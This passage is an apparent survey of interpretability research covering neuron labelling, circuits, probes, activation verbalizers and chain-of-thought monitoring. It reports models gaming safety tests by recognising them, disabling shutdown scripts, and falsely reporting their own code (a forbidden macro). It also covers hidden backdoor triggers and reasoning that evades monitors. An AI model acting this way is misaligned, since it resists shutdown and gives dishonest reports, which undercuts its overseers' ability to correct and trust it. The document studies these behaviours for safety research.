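He concedes in a footnote that the new figures for the share of neurons with one job depend on what counts as one thing and on whether weak activations are included. The strongest activations of one neuron concern the Titanic, while its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. His tools also sometimes missed what a neuron's activations had in common. They gave the Titanic neuron "unrelated jobs" because they looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations, but he describes these samples as relatively small. He included an overall score mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

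Even a small share of unexplained neurons could be a problem for safety. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, 2 to 4% of the neurons would be roughly 9,000 to 18,000, and a developer looking for something unexpected has no reason to assume that it lies in the explained neurons.

Researchers can also find meaning where there is none. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, because of a statistical error, found apparent signs of brain activity. A description of a neuron should therefore be predictive as well as plausible, and it should predict better than a description produced the same way for an untrained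 network.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most earlier work described a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what it contributes to the model's output. In a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have nothing obvious in common, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not include the name.

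A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This supports Cammarata's view that many apparent mixtures have a common purpose, but it also changes what counts as a mixture. The "John" neuron has two functions when classified by its inputs but only one when classified by its output. Both descriptions are correct, but predicting when the neuron will be active requires the one based on inputs.

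Shone and Dunlap also examined how the model recalls facts. Each fact was usually spread across many neurons, since they had to change many of them to make the model get it wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons are meaningful parts, a fairly small number of them should be enough to explain a behaviour. Some months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject.

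They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". For each sentence they measured m, the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They then scored every neuron by multiplying two numbers: the change in its activation between the two sentences, and the effect that a small change in that activation would have on m. Finally, they kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all the others to their average activations. Their measure of success was

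faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(full model) − m(none)]

where "none" is the model with every neuron set to its average. A score of 1 means that the chosen neurons reproduce the full model's preference for the right verb. The researchers also did the reverse, setting only the chosen neurons to their averages, to check that the preference disappeared and that no spare parts took over the job.

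About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both checks. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder entries were no smaller. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, because they are part of the model itself.

Arora and colleagues argue that neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons largely because of where researchers took their measurements. Many had measured the feed-forward block's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the values just before that matrix were about a hundred times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons during training, whereas nothing encourages this alignment after the second matrix.

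They also repeated Anthropic's experiment on the capital of the state containing Dallas, using neurons instead of transcoder features. They found small groups of neurons that carry out steps such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons. So the intermediate step that Anthropic found in Claude is also visible in the neurons of an ordinary open model.

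However, subject-verb agreement is a simple task, with four sentence patterns and a choice between two verb forms. The scoring method also takes the attention patterns as given, as Anthropic's graphs do.

### Goodfire's measurements

Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) in November as a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward blocks, or experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In this model, the chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations, positive or negative, and set the other 92.2% to zero. When they did this throughout the network for every token, the loss rose by 2.9%.

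They describe this as a modest effect, and in one sense it is. If the loss started at 2, it would rise by 0.058, and the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token would fall by about 6%. But a small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting a sparse autoencoder usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power, though the scores in most papers made the damage look slight. An average over ordinary text also gives almost no weight to rare behaviour. If the French assistant wrote French in one conversation out of a million, deleting the neurons responsible would hardly affect its loss.

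Tigges and colleagues next asked what the strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one with far more effect than the rest. One neuron, for example, mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

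They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each. These descriptions passed three tests that a merely plausible label would probably fail:

- Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- A model that used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations, token by token, could stand in for the neuron and undo 73% of the damage from switching it off, as a share of the most that the method could have restored.
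- The descriptions were good enough for a model to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least impressive because a passage about Colorado is much easier to distinguish from a random passage than from one about Utah. The third test is more demanding because it requires a prediction about text that nobody had yet written. All three test whether the description is right about the neuron's main use, but they could miss a use that the description leaves out.

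Such uses might appear only in unusual text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the value of a theory lies in what it predicts in unfamiliar situations, and asks how accurate the descriptions would be on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. For example, a neuron that helps the Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B to work could have an accurate description based on billions of tokens of normal text, but the description would not mention the trigger if those tokens did not contain it.

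### Larger models need more neurons

The 2.9% result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The test capped the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

In all four families of ordinary, or "dense", models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. For Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

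| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The same study questions how typical Goodfire's model is. The model has a shared expert that is always on, in addition to those the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With that expert included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If the procedure selects from all the neurons on equal terms, the model needs 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. The router may also partly explain why some neurons look specialised. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons in an expert responded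 to a narrow range of tokens largely because the router sent them a narrow range. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

None of this contradicts Cammarata's claim about individual neurons. In his account, a network with more room has more specialised neurons, so a larger model might well use more of them at a time, each with a clear function. The group plans a separate labelling study to test his 90% figure. Its existing results bear more on the step after labelling, because a person tracing how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token would have to read 286,000 labels.

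### Naming the parts and explaining the answer

Several prominent researchers doubted that the essay changes much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), another summary of the MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. He also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Both men were responding to the essay about three weeks before Goodfire published its measurements, which answer the objection that the idea is only a hunch better than the essay did.

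Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure is a judgement, because there is no agreed unit for measuring understanding. It is compatible with Cammarata's audit, which found a main function for about 90% of neuron poles, because the audit only covered how many neurons an investigator can describe one at a time. Hilton was estimating how much of the whole process anyone can explain, including how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

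The second task is much larger. The 286,000 neurons that Gemma 3 needs for one token form about 40 billion pairs. Most of those pairs probably have no important connection, but researchers have to find the ones that do. Arora and colleagues managed this for a choice between two verb forms. Explaining why a model gave a particular piece of medical advice, or why it refused a request, would involve many such choices over hundreds of tokens. A list of neurons also leaves out attention. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes the feed-forward blocks as fairly tractable already but expects researchers to need other tools for attention and the residual stream.

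Cammarata has accepted part of the criticism. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that he was not offering a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. They could matter a great deal for the French assistant. Its makers might find thousands of neurons with clear French functions, all still in place after training, but many of these would only help it read French questions. Whether it could still write an answer in French depends on how those neurons act together with the rest of the network, and its makers could not determine that by labelling single neurons.

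Labels can still be useful without a full explanation. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text, with no further training. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons' output directions also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

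## The view that partial tools are enough

Neel Nanda, who doubted that Cammarata's essay changed the big picture, used to hope for a full account of how networks work. In 2025 he told Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of this project was probably dead. He no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Late that year, his team at Google DeepMind set out an alternative in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team no longer aims for complete reverse engineering. It picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI and tries the simplest methods first, even if these don't involve looking inside the model. People who take this view can accept most of the criticisms of dictionaries, graphs and neuron labels, because they don't need any of these tools to be complete.

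### A safety test that stopped working

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In its usual tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour (conduct that the developers don't want) had dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector. They took a pair of prompts that differed in whether they suggested a test, and subtracted the activations for one from those for the other:

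v = h(test) − h(no test)

Researchers subtracted a multiple of the vector v from Sonnet 4.5's activations during the safety tests, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Nobody knew in any detail how the model recognised a test, yet the vector worked at least as well as anything from a sparse autoencoder.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the vector includes some concepts related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it could have caused the bad conduct instead of revealing it. Nanda's team doubts this happened but says researchers need to check for it.

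The team changed course partly out of disappointment. Dictionaries still left errors that showed no sign of going away, and networks still compensated for disabled parts. Models now do much of their work through long written reasoning and calls to other software, and existing methods work poorly on both. Models have also begun to show behaviour that safety researchers could once only speculate about, such as recognising when they are being tested. The team thinks that artificial general intelligence could arrive within two to five years, so it favours work that will be useful soon.

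The team judges progress by results on specific tasks. A researcher chooses a "North Star", such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, and then a "proxy task" that gives a clear result today, such as suppressing a current model's ability to recognise tests. Researchers may also follow their curiosity, but the team recommends stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would show whether the findings are real. It adopted this rule after spending much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without knowing how useful a smaller error was.

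For the French assistant, a suitable proxy task might use several small models, some trained without any French and others trained to suppress it. A tool would pass if its users could tell which were which.

### Studying models from the top down

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had reached a harsher conclusion some months earlier. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and Hiscott argued that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain a decision neuron by neuron.

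They also argue that a leading model is too large to explain fully in a short summary. Its weights fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain what they do, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. A summary that people can grasp therefore has to leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the rare cases, where risks often arise. This argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against a short explanation of one answer, such as the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin, which doesn't have to cover anything else the model can do.

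Hendrycks and Hiscott then review the field's record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision, but a 2020 study found that some maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a model with 70 billion weights used for one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources.

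Some supporters of this view recommend representation engineering, in which researchers choose a property such as honesty, find the pattern of activity across many neurons that accompanies it, and strengthen or weaken that pattern. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that single components reveal less than how those components are organised.

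Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 is an example of this approach, so Hendrycks and Nanda's team both recommend some of the same tools. In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". They still disagree about reverse engineering. Nanda's team considers it one bet among several and wants it to continue, while Hendrycks would plan as if it will fail.

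### Linear probes

The linear probe is probably the simplest tool that reads activations. It takes the list of activations h at one layer and position and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w · h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and the constant b shifts the total. As in the DPO loss, σ gives a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the property is present. To train a French probe, researchers collect activations from texts labelled "French" or "not French", then adjust w and b to make the correct labels more probable, without changing the language model. For Gaperon-8B, the probe would have 4,097 adjustable numbers, so running it on every token would take little compute.

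But an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the property. Suppose a later neuron reads the residual stream by computing v · h, where v is its own list of weights. If researchers shift the activations by some amount c along the probe's direction, the neuron computes

v · (h + cw) = v · h + c(v · w)

If v and w are perpendicular, v · w is zero and the shift does not affect the neuron. If the same is true of every later component that reads the stream, the probe can be perfectly accurate even though nothing in the model responds to the direction it found. The property may be left over from earlier processing, or it may correlate with something else that the model does use.

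According to Barez and colleagues, researchers catalogued many properties that probes could find in activations between 2016 and 2019, and the field still has to be careful about what such findings show. One check is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it does almost as well, the score reflects the probe's flexibility more than anything about the model. To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Even then, changing a direction that overlaps with others may alter more than the intended property.

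A probe for French would respond to the user's questions anyway, so the makers of the French assistant would learn more by training a probe to predict whether an ordinary model is about to answer in French, then adding that probe's direction to the assistant's activations. If the assistant then wrote fluent French, it must still have most of what it needs to do so.

### Turning activations into sentences

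A probe can answer only the question that its makers thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that doesn't require a question. They trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. It works like this:

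1. The researchers run text through the model they want to study and record the activations h at one layer and position. In most of their experiments the layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. A copy of the model, the "verbalizer", receives a prompt asking for a description. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and h takes the place of its embedding. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs.
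3. A second copy, the "reconstructor", has only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, without seeing the original text or activations, and produces an estimate ĥ.
4. The error ‖h − ĥ‖² is the training signal. The reconstructor learns to reduce it directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that led up to each activation. They measured success by the share of variance explained:

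1 − (average error) / (variance of the activations)

This was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

Nothing in the training signal requires the description to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbalizer could also score well by copying the original text. It does quote some sentences, but its descriptions are too short to reproduce the long texts used in training.

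The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description mentioned a plan to end with "rabbit". They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the related rhymes to match, then rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

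An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions presented the user as a Russian speaker well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This made them suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data. The descriptions might not have been accurate in every detail, but they led the researchers to an explanation they could check.

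### Unspoken awareness of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without mentioning it. In one scenario, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. It declined and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

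To measure how common this was, they picked 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and generated a description for each. If any of the 50 referred to a test, they counted the whole transcript as aware. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some of the individual rates:

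| Material | Transcripts with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

Flagging a transcript when any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test magnifies small errors. If each description had one chance in a thousand of wrongly mentioning a test, independently of the others, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts. In a sample of 50 real programming sessions, it flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. A rate of 26% is therefore hard to dismiss as noise, but a rate of 6% or 7% would be much less convincing.

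Nobody can directly observe whether Claude "believes" it is in a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to test awareness. It does not show how much that awareness affected Claude's behaviour. A model that recognises a programming benchmark, for example, may solve the problem as it would for a customer.

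### Where the descriptions go wrong

The descriptions contain many false statements, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. One verbalizer's description of a text about Korean history wrongly stated that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming findings by other methods. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text, because researchers have no record of the reasoning to read.

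The choice of layer also matters. The researchers studied a model that had learned to exploit known biases in the reward models used for training. Descriptions from just before the midpoint of the network mentioned the motive of exploiting these biases. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the individual biases but not the motive.

On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness of being tested than Claude had expressed in words. It sampled only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the passage where Claude wrote about a test didn't mention one. So a low score is poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

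A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that mechanistic methods can detect but the model can't describe. The Latin phrase that switches Gaperon-8B to French could be such a trigger.

Finally, the method requires a lot of computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million. The method is therefore better suited to investigating a suspicious conversation than to monitoring every conversation.

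### The Jacobian lens

Another tool from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, produces a list of words instead of sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the method. It calculates how a tiny change in a layer's activations would alter those in the final layer, at the current position and later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual unembedding step ranks every token by how strongly that activation, on average, pushes the model toward outputting it now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the prompt or the answer.

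The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its lists are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The older logit lens skips J and applies the unembedding step directly. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in one small model and at 22 of 23 in another. Both models are far smaller and older than Sonnet 4.5, so the logit lens's advantage may depend on model size. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* recommends using the J-lens to suggest hypotheses, and says to expect many false alarms and some important omissions.

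Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers altered the representation of "Spanish" that the lens had identified while Claude was processing a Spanish passage. When asked a question that depended on the language, Claude answered "Victor Hugo", who wrote in French, but it continued the passage in good Spanish. The model seems to represent the language in at least two ways, one for reporting and reasoning about it and another for writing it. The French assistant might therefore still be able to write French even if the lens found no trace of "French" in it.

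### Reading what a model writes down

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Nanda's team treats this text as another tool and often tries it first. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when a message warned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority, rather than acting on an instinct for self-preservation. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even when given this clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

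A chain of thought can be more informative than an explanation that a model gives afterwards, such as Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits the work it can do before it produces a token. A longer calculation has to pass through the tokens it writes, which people can read. The text may still be incomplete or dishonest. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade them, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, but the text it wrote never mentioned this.

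Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring this text alongside other methods and warned that it might not stay informative. Nanda and Hendrycks both signed the paper. By late 2026, there was evidence to support the warning. At the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in the institute's tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

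In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report that models which predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. They expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. If they are right, developers will have to rely more on probes, verbalizers and other tools that read activations, which are still much less developed than methods for reading text.

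### What a partial tool could miss

The main objection is that partial tools may fail in the cases that matter most. Nanda's team itself gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". This detector would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but would miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team also thinks that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that nearly all progress so far has been on the clear part. The team is willing to ignore the messy part, or to put limits on how much harm it could do. But a dangerous behaviour could depend on the messy part, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about rare cases applies here too, as well as to their own top-down methods.

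*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if researchers have to beat simple methods on task scores, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, even if it explains nothing. It particularly criticizes verbalizers, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and a verbalizer can invent the thinking it is supposed to monitor. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one person objected that the greatest scientific advances come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps.

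Nanda's team accepts that it has, strictly speaking, given up on complete reverse engineering, but says its real aim was always to make advanced AI go well. It also argues that examining a model's internals can mislead researchers as easily as studying only its behaviour. It recommends that researchers test their own proxy tasks to find where they fail, and combine evidence from tools that fail in different ways.

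How much it helps to combine tools depends on whether they miss the same cases. If three tools each miss 20% of cases and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same case only 0.8% of the time. If their misses overlap completely, the figure stays at 20%. Researchers can measure this overlap only for behaviour they already have examples of. The makers of the French assistant can do so because they can try every tool on a model that they know writes French. They would have no examples of an ability that nobody suspects, so they could not estimate how often all the tools would miss it.

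## The view that training adds a thin layer over an unchanged network

Many researchers think that post-training mostly leaves a model's abilities alone and adds a small change that determines which of them it uses. They base this view on the mathematics of training and on experiments in which a model still had an old ability after learning a new behaviour. If they are right, the French assistant's French is probably still in its weights. Its makers could make that informed guess even without an inspection tool.

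### Why learning slows down before it goes deep

Suppose a pretrained model can respond to a harmful request in only two ways, by answering or by refusing. Let d be the logit for answering minus the logit for refusing. Then

P(answer) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

At first d is 3, so the model answers 95.3% of the time. To train it to refuse, a developer minimises −log P(refuse). The slope of this loss with respect to d is

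slope = P(answer)

Training therefore pushes on the gap in proportion to how often the model would still answer. Once the gap has fallen 10 logits, to −7, the model answers 0.09% of the time and the push is about a thousandth of its original strength. The table below assumes that training adjusts the gap directly in very small steps. One unit of training is the amount that would move the gap by one logit if the push stayed at full strength.

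| Movement of the gap | P(answer) afterwards | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 50% | 4 units |
| 0 to −7 | 0.09% | 1,103 units |
| −7 to −8 | 0.03% | 1,885 units |

In a real network, training can change the gap only by changing weights. The gradient for each weight is the slope above multiplied by that weight's effect on d. The weights that would compose the answer, by recalling facts and putting them in order, are used mostly after the model has begun to answer. They have little effect on d, so their gradients are small. The training text contains only refusals, so it doesn't penalise any particular sentence of the answer either.

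Other methods slow down too. DPO trains directly on the rejected answer's words, but its updates shrink once the model clearly ranks the preferred answer higher. In reinforcement learning, once the model almost never answers, there are almost no answers for the reward model to give a low score.

Several researchers have extended the argument to replies of many tokens. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proved that the training signal concentrates on the positions where a reply's harmfulness is decided and vanishes after them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly change the early part of a reply and leave later predictions close to those of the base model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues describe the same pattern in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety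 Learning*. An intuitive reason is that a base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so there is little left to learn at later positions. Refusal therefore depends heavily on the first few tokens of the output. It also depends heavily on a few directions in the network's activations.

Two other pressures favour small changes. First, RLHF's drift penalty discourages changes that earn no extra reward. Second, wanted and unwanted skills share components. A model probably uses much of the same machinery to explain how to make a poison as to explain how to make soap, so if the training data include ordinary questions, damaging that machinery will raise the loss on them. Similarly, the French assistant still needs to read French, which favours preserving much of what it knows about the language.

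This argument shows that little in training pushes a network to dismantle an ability. But changes that move the gap could still damage the machinery as a side effect, because the two may share some weights. Researchers have to look inside trained models to find out how often this happens.

### The wrapper experiments

In an early and influential study, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) considered three things that fine-tuning might do to an unwanted ability: change its result slightly, delete it, or strengthen a different ability that takes its place. To tell these possibilities apart, they used small models whose abilities they knew in advance. Some were transformers that a tool called Tracr had compiled from a short program, and others learned from strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar.

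In the main experiment, a model first learned to count how often the letter *a* appeared in a string. Fine-tuning then taught it to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

When a model had had almost no practice with *b* during pretraining, this was apparently what it learned. It did well on new strings only if they followed the same pattern. Jain and colleagues called the added step a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of an ability that is still there. They looked for it in four ways:

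- They searched for neurons whose removal would help the model count *a* again. After fine-tuning with small steps, removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought the old skill back, and performance on the new task fell.
- They trained linear probes on each layer. In most conditions the probes could still read the number of *a*s about as well as before fine-tuning.
- They looked at attention in the compiled models. It usually still went to the letter *a*.
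- They trained the models on the old task again. Models with more practice at counting *b* recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with very little practice took about 3,000. A comparison model, which had learned to count *b* first and had never specialised in *a*, needed 4,500 steps and a larger step size.

All four methods support the same conclusion, though the last result is weaker for the models with little practice, because 3,000 steps is not much less than 4,500.

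Fine-tuning sometimes changed more than a thin layer. The researchers used step sizes either 10 or 100 times smaller than in pretraining, and the clearest internal changes appeared only with the tenfold reduction. Probes became worse at reading the old count when the model had also had little practice with *b*. In the compiled models, attention moved away from *a* only when the training data did not allow the shortcut. OLMo 2's thirtyfold reduction in step size falls between the two settings, so these experiments don't show which result to expect from a real assistant.

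Jain and colleagues also ran an experiment with text closer to ordinary language. They trained small models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, then used three fine-tuning methods, each at two step sizes, to stop the twists. Finally, they trained the six resulting models to write twists again, along with a control model whose pretraining had included no twists.

| Steps of retraining | Stories with a twist, six fine-tuned models | Stories with a twist, control |
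|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12–69% | 12% |
| 30 | 44–88% | 31% |
| 300 | 50–81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75–94% | 81% |

Some of the fine-tuned models had hardly stopped writing twists, so they had a head start. The fairest comparison is with the two that, like the control, began by writing twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps they reached 44% and 56%, while the control reached 31%. Almost all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each comes from only about 16 stories. If so, the difference between 44% and 31% is two stories. The loss on stories with twists is stronger evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

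### How preference training reduced toxicity

The wrapper experiments used supervised fine-tuning on artificial tasks. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied DPO on natural text, training the small model GPT-2 medium on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, its automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

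Before training, Lee and colleagues had found neurons whose output directions promote insults and obscenities. After training, these directions and the rest of the network were essentially unchanged, but the neurons were less active. Each neuron's activation depends on k · x, where x is the residual stream and k is the neuron's list of input weights. Training had shifted the stream by a small amount δ, which changes this product by k · δ. If that change is negative enough, a neuron that used to become active stays off. To check this explanation, they edited a handful of the neurons directly, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

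The shift came from tiny changes DPO made to the output directions of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons were inactive on these prompts, but GPT-2's nonlinear function gives an inactive neuron an activation slightly below zero, so it still adds a little to the stream, opposite to its output direction. The effects of the changes added up across neurons.

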